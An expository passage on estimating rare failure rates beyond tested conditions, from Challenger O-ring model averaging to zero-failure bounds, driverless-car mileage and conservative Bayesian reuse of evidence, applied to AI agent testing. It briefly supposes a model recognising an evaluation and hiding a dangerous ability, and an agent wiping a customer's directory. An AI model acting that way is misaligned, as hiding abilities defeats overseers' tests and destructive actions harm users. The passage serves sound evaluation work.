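Draper included uncertainty about the curve in the interval by averaging over six models. Three use temperature alone, one for each of the three link functions. A fourth adds leak-check pressure to the logit model, and a fifth adds the square of temperature, which lets the curve reverse direction. The sixth has no temperature effect, a conclusion some people in the launch debate favored.

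Each model started with a prior probability of one in six. Bayes' rule multiplied this prior by a score for how well the model had predicted the flights, with a penalty for extra coefficients. The outcome throughout is erosion of a single primary O-ring.

| Model | Weight after seeing the flights | Mean at 31°F | Variance at 31°F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complementary log-log | 0.282 | 0.97 | 0.009 |
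| Logit | 0.286 | 0.90 | 0.023 |
| Probit | 0.300 | 0.85 | 0.033 |
| Logit with pressure | 0.064 | 0.88 | 0.031 |
| Logit with temperature squared | 0.063 | 0.54 | 0.204 |
| No temperature effect | 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.0003 |

If model *i* has weight *w*, mean *m* and variance *v*, the combined forecast has a mean *M* and a variance in two parts:

*M* = Σ *w*ᵢ*m*ᵢ = 0.88

Variance = Σ *w*ᵢ*v*ᵢ + Σ *w*ᵢ(*m*ᵢ − *M*)² = 0.0338 + 0.0135 = 0.0473

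The first part is uncertainty about each model's coefficients. The second is disagreement between the models, which makes up nearly 30% of the total. An analyst who treats one model as correct sets the second part to zero.

Averaging hardly changed the central estimate. The logistic analysis by Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley also had a mean of 0.88, with a 90% interval of 0.5 to 1. Draper's 90% interval is wider, from 0.33 to 1, and contains the true value with 90% probability if the models and their priors are reasonable. Lavine's range has the same endpoints but is a set of values that fit the data equally well, with no probability attached.

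Draper also expressed the result as an equivalent number of observations. A beta distribution is a standard way to describe uncertainty about a probability, and the sum of its two parameters indicates how many yes-or-no observations it is worth. The sum is about 2.9 for the single logistic model and about 1.3 for the six models together. By the six-model figure, 138 O-rings observed in warmer weather provide about as much information about 31°F as one O-ring observed at that temperature.

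The extra width comes mostly from two models that received little weight. The model with temperature squared has a weight of 6% but contributes about 43% of the total variance. Most of its forecast distribution for 31°F lies near 0 or 1, with about a third below 5%. The model therefore assigns substantial probability to extreme cold nearly eliminating erosion, which contradicts the engineers' reason for worrying about cold.

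If an analyst drops that model and the one with no temperature effect, then rescales the other four weights, the total variance falls from 0.047 to about 0.025, close to the 0.023 for the logit alone. Disagreement between models falls to about 9% of the total. So the wider interval depends more on whether the analyst allows curves that turn down in the cold than on the choice among the three usual link functions.

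The flights offer little help with that choice. Draper's approximation divides a model's weight by about 4.7 for each extra coefficient that does not improve the fit. The squared-temperature model has about the weight that this penalty alone would give it, so adding a bend to the curve barely improves the fit, but the flights also give little evidence against a bend.

Draper argues that adding ever more models would not leave us completely ignorant about 31°F, because engineering judgment supports monotonicity and the additional models would be variations on it. This is reasonable, but it also counts against giving the squared-temperature model so much influence.

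The starting weights are also a matter of judgment. In the discussion printed with Draper's paper, the statistician A. P. Grieve objected that not everyone would begin with six equally likely models, and recommended showing how the answer changes with the prior. Draper had found that doubling the prior weight on any one model made little difference, but a stronger prior can matter more. A manager who was 90% sure that temperature had no effect, and divided the other 10% equally among the remaining five models, would still be about 18% sure after seeing the flight data.

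*A conservation law for posterior predictive variance* (2024) extends the analysis to 24 models by combining the three link functions with different sets of explanatory variables. It splits the predictive variance into uncertainty within a model, differences between sets of variables, and differences between link functions, which helps an analyst see which modeling choice needs more work. The paper also attributes the launch decision to choosing a single model and ignoring the others, but the participants in the teleconference had no fitted model.

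### Adding engineering judgment

Because the flight data contain so little information about 31°F, several statisticians have also used other sources. In one method, which Bedrick and colleagues illustrated with the shuttle data in 1996, an expert estimates the probability of failure at chosen temperatures. This is easier than estimating the coefficients of a logistic curve.

*Synthetic Priors* (2026) also estimates the chance that at least one O-ring on a flight fails. Its prior for 31°F has a mean of 80% and as much weight as data from ten launches. Adding data from the 23 real flights gives an estimate of 87%, with a 95% interval of 62% to 99%. With a flat prior, which treats all values of the coefficients as equally likely, the estimate is 98.8% and the interval is 89% to 100%.

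Expert opinion made the interval wider because a flat prior on the coefficients is far from neutral about 31°F. The flat prior includes many very steep curves, and nearly all of them give a probability close to 0 or 1 that far from the data. The flight data then rule out most of the curves that would make cold launches safe. Much of the narrower interval's apparent precision therefore comes from a prior that nobody would have chosen if they had looked at what it implied.

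The expert prior adds the equivalent of ten launches at a temperature where the real record has none, so the expert's opinion strongly influences the answer. It also changes the estimates inside the tested range, raising the interval at 81°F from 0–21% to 4–30%. Anyone who chooses 80% for 31°F after the accident also does so knowing the outcome of that launch.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz propose replacing the regression with a forecasting model that keeps the same theoretical structure at every temperature. The model relies on Bayes' rule, which gave the damage rates for cold and warm launches and is true at 31°F as well as at 70°F, whereas a logistic curve may describe damage well at one temperature and badly at the other. The flights show how often damaged and undamaged O-rings occurred at temperatures from 53°F to 81°F, but someone has to judge how those patterns, which are the model's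 inputs, would continue in colder weather.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz give that job to engineers. A group of experts can use a structured procedure to assess the prior probability of damage, and the model then produces several forecasts for 31°F, each assuming a different strength of temperature effect. The decision-maker can choose one of these or use a lower bound. The extrapolation still depends on judgment as much as before, but engineers can debate that judgment, since many could say how much stiffer an O-ring gets between 53°F and 31°F, while few have a view on whether to use a probit or logit model.

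Other rocket programs provide a further check, and Martz and Zimmer drew on them in a 1992 analysis of the boosters' risk of catastrophic failure. The National Research Council gives a long-run failure rate of one in 50 for solid rocket motors of a mature design, or about one in 25 for the shuttle's pair. It recommends dividing that rate among the possible causes of failure and then adjusting for differences in design. The shuttle's second O-ring suggested a lower risk than on similar rockets, but the layout of its insulation suggested a higher one.

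Dalal, Fowlkes and Hoadley estimated a 2% probability of failure at 60°F and 13% at 31°F. The other rockets' failure rate of 4% per launch falls between these estimates, which makes them look plausible. But the 4% is an average over whatever conditions those rockets flew in, so it doesn't measure how much a very cold launch would increase the risk of failure.

### Pessimism as a choice of curve

Fygenson (2008), in *Modeling and Predicting Extrapolated Probabilities with Outlooks*, starts from the position that data cannot show which model is right beyond the tested range. If someone must still choose a curve, Fygenson wants the choice to reflect the decision-maker's openly stated outlook.

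Fygenson treats the link function as a decision weighting function, a concept from economics that describes how people inflate or discount probabilities when they make choices, and ranks link functions by how pessimistic they are. On Draper's figures for 31°F, for example, a pessimist would prefer the complementary log-log, with a mean of 97%, to the probit, with 85%. Fygenson accounts for model uncertainty separately inside the tested range. Outside it, the method uses flexible curves that must match the chosen degree of pessimism.

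The journal invited other statisticians to comment, and its editor summarized their views in *Pessimistic Outlook with an Optimistic Outlook* (Xuming He, 2008). McCullagh and Bernardo objected that the approach lacks a loss function that is independent of the probability model. A loss function measures how bad each outcome would be.

Suppose, for example, that losing the shuttle is 20 times as bad as delaying the launch. Then launching makes sense only if the risk is below 5%. If the best estimate is 4%, the decision is to launch. An analyst who switches to a more pessimistic curve because lives are at stake might get 13% and recommend a delay. But the factor of 20 was already meant to account for those lives, so the analyst has counted them twice. Someone facing different stakes could not reuse the 13% estimate either.

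The objection is sound, but it does not solve Fygenson's original problem. A separate loss function determines what to do at a failure probability of 4% or 13%, but not which curve is right at 31°F. If two curves fit equally well and fall on opposite sides of the 5% line, the choice between them determines whether to launch.

Other discussants accepted the aim but suggested different methods. Portnoy, and separately Kaiser and Nordman, offered other definitions of pessimism. Larsen expressed pessimism through a Bayesian prior, and Liu connected the work to Dempster–Shafer theory, which lets an analyst leave some belief unassigned. Liu thought the Challenger example was the least interesting part of the paper because nobody disputed what the decision should have been.

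### Why a wider interval counted against launching

Draper concluded that allowing for model uncertainty strengthened the case against launching. The acceptable risk of losing a crew was small, so an erosion rate anywhere from 33% to 100% was alarming. The additional models did not help the case for launch because they did not put substantial weight on low erosion rates at 31°F.

Draper states this more strongly, writing that the wider analysis makes it even more probable that the risk of catastrophe exceeded any acceptably small level. For erosion alone, Draper's fitted distributions do not quite support that, because the probability of an erosion rate below 10% rises from less than 0.1% with the logistic model to about 1% with all six models. The median erosion rate also rises, from 0.95 to 0.98, but neither change would have altered a sensible decision.

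The stronger reason concerns the burden of proof. The engineers required evidence of safety, and a record worth about one observation at 31°F was plainly not enough. A wider interval made this clearer. But the managers required proof of danger, so they could have taken a wider interval as one more reason to go ahead.

In other cases, model uncertainty can weaken the argument against using a system. If the developer of the hypothetical coding agent saw only the curve that puts the failure rate for five-hour jobs above 99.99%, they would abandon those jobs. The curve that puts it at 24% might make it worth running trial jobs to find out the actual rate.

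Draper's other example was a set of forecasts for the price of oil in 1986. Ten economic models, all using the same reference scenario, gave an average of $39 a barrel and a 90% range of $27 to $51. Governments and companies invested about $500 billion based on forecasts like these. When Draper included 11 other scenarios and allowed for errors in each model's predictions, the 90% range became $20 to $92. The wider range was a reason to hedge in this case, because investors could lose money if the price was far from $39 in either direction. The actual price was about $13, below even the wider range.

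## What failure-free tests prove, and where the proof stops

The O-ring record included nine damaged O-rings, which gave statisticians a trend to fit, but AI developers often have to estimate the risk of a kind of failure that has never appeared in testing. Suppose the hypothetical coding agent, which left the code broken on ten of its 1,000 test tasks, never wiped a directory. The observed rate of wiped directories is zero, but the agent might still wipe a customer's directory.

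### The zero-failure bound

Let *f* be the failure probability on one use. If the trials are independent, the chance that all *n* of them pass is (1 − *f*)^*n*. A high failure probability would make a clean record unlikely, so a tester can rule out any value of *f* that would produce one less than 5% of the time. For a general confidence level *c*, the upper bound comes from solving:

(1 − *f*)^*n* = 1 − *c*, which gives *f* = 1 − (1 − *c*)^(1/*n*)

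After 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is 0.3%. If the agent wipes a directory once in 20,000 tasks, this bound is 60 times the true rate. The bound is correct, but 1,000 trials are too few to show how rare the failure is.

The rule of three is a shortcut for the same calculation. When *f* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *f* is close to −*f*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3, so the 95% bound is about 3/*n*. At 99% confidence, it is about 4.6/*n*.

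*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a proposed framework for deciding when to deploy AI systems, gives the number of failure-free trials needed for three targets at 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows the number needed under Hoeffding's inequality, a more general bound.

| Failure probability to rule out | Clean trials, exact bound | Clean trials, Hoeffding |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 29 | 150 |
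| 1% | 299 | 14,979 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,497,867 |

Hoeffding's inequality applies to any independent results between 0 and 1, including partial scores. The chance that the observed average falls below the true average by *t* or more is at most e^(−2*nt*²). With no failures, the shortfall *t* equals *f*, so the bound on *f* is √(ln(1/(1 − *c*)) / (2*n*)). This bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, while the exact bound shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/*n*. Hoeffding's bound is looser because it must also hold for results that vary widely, and the results of a test that almost always passes hardly vary.

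The difference is enormous for very small targets. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes using Hoeffding's inequality to plan tests that would certify a failure probability of 10^−9 at 99% confidence. That would take about 2.3 × 10^18 trials, compared with 4.6 × 10^9 under the exact bound. The paper's method averages scores instead of counting failures, so it can't use the exact bound as it stands. But a regulator who wants a failure rate from pass-or-fail trials should use the exact bound.

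The 95% describes the method and is not the probability that *f* is below the bound. A system that fails once in 1,000 uses still has a 5% chance of passing 2,995 trials in a row, and a much higher chance of passing a smaller test. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates that such a system has a 59% chance of passing all 520 prompts in AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests.

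Kaur also compares how well a clean result separates two possible failure rates. Passing all 520 prompts is about 14 times as likely if the failure rate is 0.5% as if it is 1%, so a clean result is good evidence about common failures. It is only 1.3 times as likely at 0.05% as at 0.1%, which makes the same result almost useless for rare failures.

### Targets that testing cannot reach

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test software for uses such as flight control. In their main example, the software may have at most a 10^−9 chance of failing in a ten-hour mission, or about one failure in 10^10 hours. At that rate, the first failure would take an average of 1.1 million years with one test unit, or 114 years with 10,000 units. Ruling out a higher failure rate at 95%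 confidence would take about three times as long, with no failures.

One possible shortcut is to fix each bug and extrapolate the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's failure probability per input fell from 98% to 0.08% as programmers removed bugs. The fitted line reached the required rate after 23 bugs, but finding the 23rd would take about 340,000 years. The trend would also have to continue for more than 11 orders of magnitude beyond the data.

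Faster testing saves time only if the real system receives inputs slowly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to about 16 months. A flight-control system receives at least ten inputs a second, so testers cannot run inputs through it much faster than real use does.

Engineers can also have several teams write the same program, run all the versions, and use the majority output. If each of three versions fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion runs. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they found far more joint failures than independent versions would produce. Testing may not reveal this problem in a more reliable system. Butler and Finelli give an example in which 100 years of testing would probably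 show no joint failures, even though the real risk was hundreds of times what it would be if the versions failed independently.

AI developers face the same question when they add a monitor to an agent. Suppose the agent's own safeguards fail on 10% of dangerous requests and the monitor fails on 20%. If their failures are independent, both fail on 2% of requests, but Srivastava notes that without that assumption the figure could be anywhere from 0 to 10%.

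Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion with Bayesian statistics in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). They found that, with a prior meant to represent ignorance, software that has run for some time without failing has only about an even chance of running that long again without failing. For separate trials, if every value of the failure probability *f* is equally likely at the start, the chance of passing the next *m* trials after passing the first *n* is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1), which is about a half when *m* equals *n*. More confidence requires other evidence, which conservative Bayesian methods are designed to add without overstating it.

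These results concern extremely low target failure rates. Showing that a system meets the strictest per-use level in IEC 61508, about one failure in 10,000 uses, takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. Many AI developers could run that many short tasks, although they might struggle to check all the results.

### Miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock of RAND, a research organization, applied the zero-failure bound to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). They used a rate for human drivers of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, driverless cars would have to drive 3/(1.09 × 10^−8), or about 275 million, miles without a death. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article on the study, gives the same figure. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 miles an hour around the clock would need 12.5 years to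 drive that far.

The robotaxi company Waymo says its driverless cars had covered nearly that distance, more than 270 million miles, by the end of June 2026. But 275 million miles is enough only if nobody dies. One death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two to about 578 million.

A company can show a reduction in more common outcomes, such as injuries, much sooner than a reduction in deaths. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, found 81% fewer over about 50 million miles. These results make a lower death rate plausible, but how much lower depends on how injuries and deaths are related for these cars.

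The roads also differ. Quartz (2026) reports analysts' concern that Waymo drives only on pre-mapped urban roads, while the human death rate covers the whole country. Even a billion failure-free miles in cities would not bound the failure rate on rural roads.

### What the bound assumes

The zero-failure bound depends only on *n* and *c*, so a well-designed test and a poor one give the same bound if they have the same number of failure-free trials. The bound is valid only if the trials are independent random draws from the deployment distribution, the system does not change, and testers detect every failure.

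AI tests often violate independence because test writers produce many prompts from one template. A model that handles one version correctly will probably handle the others. To account for this, Kaur divides the number of prompts by 1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*, where *m* is the number of prompts in each family and *ρ* is the correlation between their results. With 25 prompts per family and a correlation of 0.1, 2,995 prompts count as about 880, and the bound rises from 0.1% to about 0.34%. If all the prompts in a family pass or fail together, the 2,995 prompts count as only about 120, and the bound is 2.5%. Kaur calls this correction a heuristic and recommends a model that includes the correlation directly.

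Repeated sampling creates the same problem. In one analysis, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) uses 9,000 responses from each model but only 90 prompts. The responses give precise failure rates for those prompts, but the sample size for estimating performance on new prompts is closer to 90.

Kaur also warns against counting each prompt as a separate trial in an adaptive red-teaming campaign, where an expert tries to provoke harmful behavior and learns from each attempt. A hundred connected attempts count as one trial. Another trial would require a fresh start, preferably with a different expert.

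It is also hard to guarantee that the system stays the same, because developers keep changing an AI product's model, instructions, tools and permissions. Srivastava proposes recording which components each test result depends on, so that a major change to the model invalidates some results but leaves others valid. This is more practical than restarting every test after every change, but it requires developers to know the dependencies. Nobody has yet shown that the framework leads to better decisions.

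Repairs can also make a clean record misleading. Suppose a developer runs 299 trials, fixes any failures and repeats until a batch is clean. If the fixes do nothing and the real failure probability stays at 1%, each batch still has a 5% chance of passing. The chance of getting a clean batch within ten attempts is about 40%.

Dividing the bound by the detection rate corrects for failures the tester misses. If the tester notices only half of the failures, 2,995 trials with no observed failures support a bound of 0.2% instead of 0.1%. The tester must know the detection rate to make this correction. For red-teaming, Kaur recommends estimating it with a positive control, which means running the same procedure on a model known to have the dangerous ability and measuring how often the procedure reveals it. The estimate can still be too high if the model under test recognizes the evaluation and hides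 the ability.

In a study of failure detection, Li and colleagues used data from real coding-agent sessions to bound the chance that the next session would contain a new kind of failure. They needed 3,045 sessions on average to get that bound below 10%. Slightly fewer trials without a failure would be enough to bound an ordinary failure rate below 0.1%. The bound on new kinds of failure was so much higher because the agents kept failing in new ways, and the researchers sorted the failures into 538 categories.

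Li and colleagues then let an imperfect automated labeler judge most sessions and checked a random sample of its decisions. The sessions that needed a reliable label fell from 3,045 to 896, but the total rose to 8,943. This method works only if every real failure has some chance of being checked. Otherwise, the labeler could miss one kind of failure every time without anyone noticing.

The test prompts may also differ from what users send. Kaur compared two public test sets of harmful requests with 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a scale where higher scores mean more similar wording or meaning, the test prompts scored about 0.18 against one another and 0.06 against the real queries. A failure-free result on those prompts therefore does not give a failure rate for ordinary use. The difference is not necessarily a flaw in a test of deliberate misuse, since attackers do not write like ordinary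 users, but Kaur found no large public collection of real attacks to check the tests against.

### Reweighting and overlap

A general formula covers the reweighting that corrected the coding agent's failure rate for a different mix of tasks. Let *p* now stand for a condition's share of the tests, *q* for its share of deployment and *w* for the weight *q*/*p*. With *y* equal to 1 for a failure and 0 for a pass, the estimated failure rate is:

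Σ *w*ᵢ*y*ᵢ / Σ *w*ᵢ

In the coding agent's case, each of the 800 five-minute tests has a weight of 0.375 and each of the 200 half-hour tests has a weight of 3.5, which again gives 2.25%.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise. If every result has the same variance *σ*², the variance of the weighted average is *σ*² Σ*w*² / (Σ*w*)². An ordinary average of *n* results has a variance of *σ*²/*n*. Setting these equal gives the effective sample size, the number of unweighted tests that would be equally precise:

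*n*_eff = (Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 1,000² / (800 × 0.375² + 200 × 3.5²) ≈ 390

Suppose the agent wipes no directories in any of the 1,000 tests. It might still wipe directories only on half-hour tasks, which make up 200 of the tests but 70% of customer use. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate for those tasks is 1.5%, so the overall bound is about 1.04%. Putting the effective sample size of 390 into the rule of three would give 0.77%, which is too low because effective sample size measures average precision, while a worst-case bound depends on the condition with the fewest tests relative to its use.

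Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Evaluation of Language Models with Cheap Auxiliary Signals*, combine deployment weights with cheap information, such as another model's judgments, so that an evaluator needs fewer expert labels. They tested the method for separate conditions on eight benchmarks, but they support the deployment-weighted version only with theory. Like the coding agent's calculation, that version assumes that the success rate within each condition stays the same.

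An overall result can depend heavily on the share of testing done in each condition. In the IIHS study, Waymo's crash rate was 68% lower than human drivers' overall, but 76% lower in Phoenix and only 35% lower in San Francisco. The overall figure is therefore not a reliable guide for a company planning to expand mainly in San Francisco.

Reweighting also requires overlap, meaning that every condition in deployment has some chance of appearing in the tests. When overlap is thin, a few results dominate the estimate. If only one of the 1,000 tests is a five-hour job, its weight of 200 reduces the effective sample size to about 24.

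With no five-hour tests, the formula still returns 2.25%, because the missing jobs add nothing to either sum. The figure applies only to the tested kinds of task, but nothing in the calculation shows this. As a safeguard, Li and colleagues suggest that testers who can sample from the deployment distribution draw some of their tests from it. If a tenth of the tests come from it, no weight can exceed 10.

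### When 2% of use is untested

Suppose a developer has 2,995 clean trials that meet all the conditions for the bound, but 2% of deployment lies outside the tested range. The overall failure rate is:

0.98 × (rate in tested conditions) + 0.02 × (rate in untested conditions)

The trials show with 95% confidence that the failure rate in tested conditions is below 0.1%. With no assumption about the untested conditions, the rate there can be anything from 0% to 100%. Since 98% of use is in tested conditions and 2% is in untested ones, the overall bound is 0.98 × 0.1% + 0.02 × 100%, or about 2.1%, which is 21 times the bound for tested use.

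Economists call a quantity like this partially identified because the data can only limit it to a range. Ten times as many clean trials would lower the bound only from 2.1% to 2.01%. Kaur argues more generally that a clean test alone places no upper limit on the deployed failure rate, because a system could always fail only in conditions that are almost absent from the tests but make up nearly all of deployment.

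The 2% is an estimate. If the developer samples 1,000 real requests and finds that 20 are outside the tested range, the true share could be as high as 2.9% at 95% confidence. That would raise the overall bound to about 3%. Before release, the developer may have no real requests to sample.

The estimate also depends on how finely the developer divides the conditions. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) measures how much of deployment falls in conditions with too little data. It uses the Good–Turing method, which estimates the chance of meeting a new category from the number of categories seen exactly once. If 50 of 1,000 requests are the only examples of their category, about 5% of future requests should belong to new categories. Tests with wearable sensors showed that the poorly covered share can grow sharply as the categories become more realistic. A developer who records only task length might count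 2% of use as untested, then find a much larger share after adding language and tool access.

### What an added assumption is worth

Even a small amount of evidence about the untested 2% greatly reduces the bound.

| Evidence or assumption about the untested 2% | Highest failure rate there | Overall upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 2.1% |
| 29 clean trials in those conditions | 10% | 0.3% |
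| 299 clean trials in those conditions | 1% | 0.12% |
| At most ten times the bound for tested use | 1% | 0.12% |

The rows with new trials add two separate 95% bounds, which both hold with at least 90% confidence. The last two rows give the same result, so a developer who assumes unfamiliar tasks are at most ten times as risky is claiming as much as 299 clean trials would show. A developer who can afford those trials should run them.

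Smoothness is the assumption that the failure rate changes only gradually with a covariate. The coding agent's failure rate rose in proportion to task length, reaching 3% at half an hour. If it rises no faster than that up to five hours, it is at most 30% for five-hour jobs. If a fifth of use is five-hour jobs, the overall rate is then at most 1.8% + 0.2 × 30%, or 7.8%. Without the smoothness assumption, the limit would be 21.8%. These figures ignore sampling error. Monotonicity, the assumption behind Lavine's range for O-rings, would give only a minimum of 3% for the five-hour jobs.

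The developer can check the smoothness assumption by running one-hour and two-hour jobs, where the limits would be 6% and 12%. Rates clearly above those limits would refute it, while rates below them would support it up to two hours. The trend could still change later, as Fithian found it does at about 30 minutes. Smoothness also requires a scale with intermediate values. There are tasks between half an hour and five hours long, but there may be nothing halfway between a sealed copy of the code and a live system.

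A developer who knows how failures arise can use that mechanism instead of a general assumption about the curve. Suppose the agent has a 3% chance of breaking the code in each half hour, whatever happened earlier. A five-hour job then fails with probability 1 − 0.97^10, or about 26%. The developer can check the assumption of a constant 3% chance by recording when failures occur and whether an early mistake makes later ones more likely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes poor recovery from errors, which suggests that 26% could be too low.

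Some safeguards do not depend on the model's behavior. If the operating system refuses every request to delete a customer's files, an unfamiliar task does not make deletion more likely. The developer still has to test the block by deliberately causing the failures it should stop. In Srivastava's invented example, failures cause harm in 12 of 40 trials without a safeguard and 1 of 80 with it. The observed rates give a 96% reduction, but the reduction is only 59% if the true rate is at the low end of its uncertainty interval without the safeguard and at the high end with it.

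Levy and Perl instead rely on a statistical assumption. Their method makes small changes to an input, records the model's confidence in the most likely wrong answer, and fits a normal curve to those scores. The curve can give a probability for failures too rare to observe. In one check on a language model, the estimates were within 0.17 percentage points of the true values, even though the scores did not follow a normal curve. That is accurate enough to measure a 6% failure rate. But the error is 1.7 million times the 10^−9 target in their example of an automatic braking system, so the check does not support using the method there.

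### Are worst-case bounds too loose to use?

As a forecast, 2.1% is probably far too high, because it assumes the agent fails on every unfamiliar task. But the bound is useful for deciding what to test next. About 27,000 more failure-free trials in familiar conditions would lower it by only 0.09 percentage points, while 29 failure-free trials in the untested conditions would lower it to 0.3%.

A loose bound can also be enough for a decision. If customers review every change and can easily undo it, a 2.1% failure rate may be acceptable. If the limit is 0.5%, the developer can release the agent for tested tasks and send the rest to people. Levy and Perl propose a similar arrangement for cars, in which a monitor detects conditions outside the certified range and triggers a safe fallback. If a monitor caught 90% of the untested tasks and people handled those without failure, the untested share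 would fall to 0.2% and the overall bound to about 0.3%. The developer would need separate evidence for the 90% figure, ideally from kinds of task that the monitor's designers had not seen.

The objection is much stronger when even a very rare failure is unacceptable. If the limit is one failure in a million uses, an untested share of 0.01% puts the worst-case bound at least 100 times above that limit. Developers who used only that bound could almost never release anything, so they have to assume something about untested conditions. A barrier that engineers can test separately is usually a better basis for that assumption than a curve fitted to common failures.

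Li and colleagues also point out that sampling cannot limit the expected harm from unseen failures if an event too rare to detect could do unlimited damage. For an agent that makes payments, a hard spending cap would limit the loss from such an event even if its probability remained unknown.

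## Carrying a safety record over to new conditions

A driverless car that has driven safely through a winter will probably cope with summer in the same city, but that probability is hard to express in a safety case. The standard IEC 61508 accepts past use as evidence only for an identical system in identical conditions. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) find this too strict, because a small change usually makes a record less relevant but not worthless. Conservative Bayesian inference is a way to calculate how much the old record still counts as evidence.

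### Using the worst prior

Ordinary Bayesian inference needs a prior probability for every possible failure rate. When failures are rare, the result can depend on parts of the prior that nobody had a reason to choose, as it did with the flat prior for O-rings. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the few beliefs they can defend, then reports the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs gives after the data. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022) likens this to Lavine's work and contrasts it with Draper's averaging over models, which does not guarantee a cautious answer.

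Suppose the coding agent's developer is 80% sure, from reviews of its safeguards, that it wipes a directory on at most one task in 10,000. The developer wants to be 95% sure that the rate is at most one in 1,000. The worst prior has just two points. It puts the 80% at exactly one in 10,000, the rate within the stated belief that makes a clean record least likely. The other 20% goes just above one in 1,000, the unacceptable rate that makes a clean record most likely. Each clean trial then multiplies the odds in the agent's favor by 0.9999/0.999, or about 1.0009:

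odds after *n* clean trials = (0.8 / 0.2) × 1.0009^*n*

Reaching 95% confidence, or odds of 19 to 1, takes 1,731 clean trials, compared with 2,995 under the zero-failure bound. If the developer had been only 50% sure at the start, the conservative method would have required 3,270. No number of clean trials could support a claim that the failure rate is below one in 10,000, because the developer stated no belief about lower rates. As an assessor adds more beliefs, the result approaches that of ordinary Bayesian inference, according to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025).

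Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the same calculation to driverless cars in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. To show that the cars are at least as safe as human drivers, an assessor who is already 90% sure that the cars are 100 times safer than human drivers needs 69 million miles without a death, compared with RAND's 275 million. An assessor who is only 10% sure needs 476 million.

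The method also requires more miles than a flat prior once failures occur. To show a death rate 20% below that of human drivers after 43 deaths, the assessor with the 90% belief would need 79 billion miles, compared with 6.4 billion under a flat prior.

### A new city or a new version

Zhao and colleagues then supposed that the company moves its cars from City A to City B, or replaces software version A with version B. The assessor needs a belief about how the two failure rates are related. They expressed this belief as φ, the probability that B's failure rate is no higher than A's.

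If φ is 100%, every mile in A counts as a mile in B, and a company with 69 million clean miles in A needs no further miles in B. It needs about 19 million more in B if φ is 99%, and about 170 million more if φ is 80%.

That last figure is odd because 69 million miles were enough for City A on its own. The difference arises because the assessor started 90% sure that the cars were extremely safe in A, but had no such direct belief about B. Zhao and colleagues advise against simply discarding the record from A, but suggest comparing the results with and without it.

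Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) show in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that an assessor who uses all their beliefs about A's failure rate as the prior for B will be too optimistic after clean trials of B, even if B is certainly no worse than A. The change from A to B might have turned terrible failure rates into mediocre ones, and mediocre rates take many more clean trials to rule out.

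### From winter to summer

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026), in *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, studied a driverless car that moves from winter driving (A) to summer driving (B) in the same city. *X*_A and *X*_B are its unknown failure probabilities per driving scenario. The assessor states three beliefs:

Pr(*X*_A ≤ ε) = θ

Pr(*X*_B ≤ ε) = θ

Pr(*X*_B ≤ *X*_A) = φ

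In their example, ε is one in 10,000, θ is 80% and φ is 90%, and the target is a failure probability of at most one in 1,000 in summer. They report that, with 200 clean summer scenarios, confidence in meeting this target rises from 84.4% with no winter record to about 89.9% with 1,000 clean winter scenarios. They estimate that those 1,000 winter scenarios can replace about 120 summer ones.

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues describe their results as guaranteed lower bounds, but the 89.9% is too high to be one. Salako and colleagues had already worked out the worst prior for these three beliefs. With the numbers from the winter example, it has four points:

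| Failure probability in A | Failure probability in B | Prior weight | After 1,000 clean trials in A | After 10,000 clean trials in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 70% | 82% | 72% |
| 0 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 13% | 28% |
| Just over 1 in 1,000 | Just over 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 5% | 0% |
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 10% | 0% | 0% |

The prior weights satisfy all three beliefs because the first two rows add up to 80% for A, the first and last add up to 80% for B, and B is no worse than A in every row except the second. Updating this prior on 1,000 clean winter scenarios and 200 clean summer ones gives 84.7% confidence in the summer target, so these beliefs don't guarantee 89.9%. The worst case without the winter record is 82.7%, so the winter record adds about 2 percentage points instead of 5.5.

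### No trials in the new conditions

Sometimes the assessor has no trials in B at all. Suppose that, after the data from A, they are 95% sure that *X*_A is below the target and 90% sure that B is no worse than A. If both are true, *X*_B must be below the target too. The chance that at least one is false cannot exceed 5% + 10%, so:

Pr(*X*_B is below the target) ≥ 0.95 + 0.90 − 1 = 0.85

This holds however the two beliefs are related, but both percentages must be updated on the data. An analyst could easily make the mistake of updating the confidence in A after a long clean record while leaving φ at its initial value.

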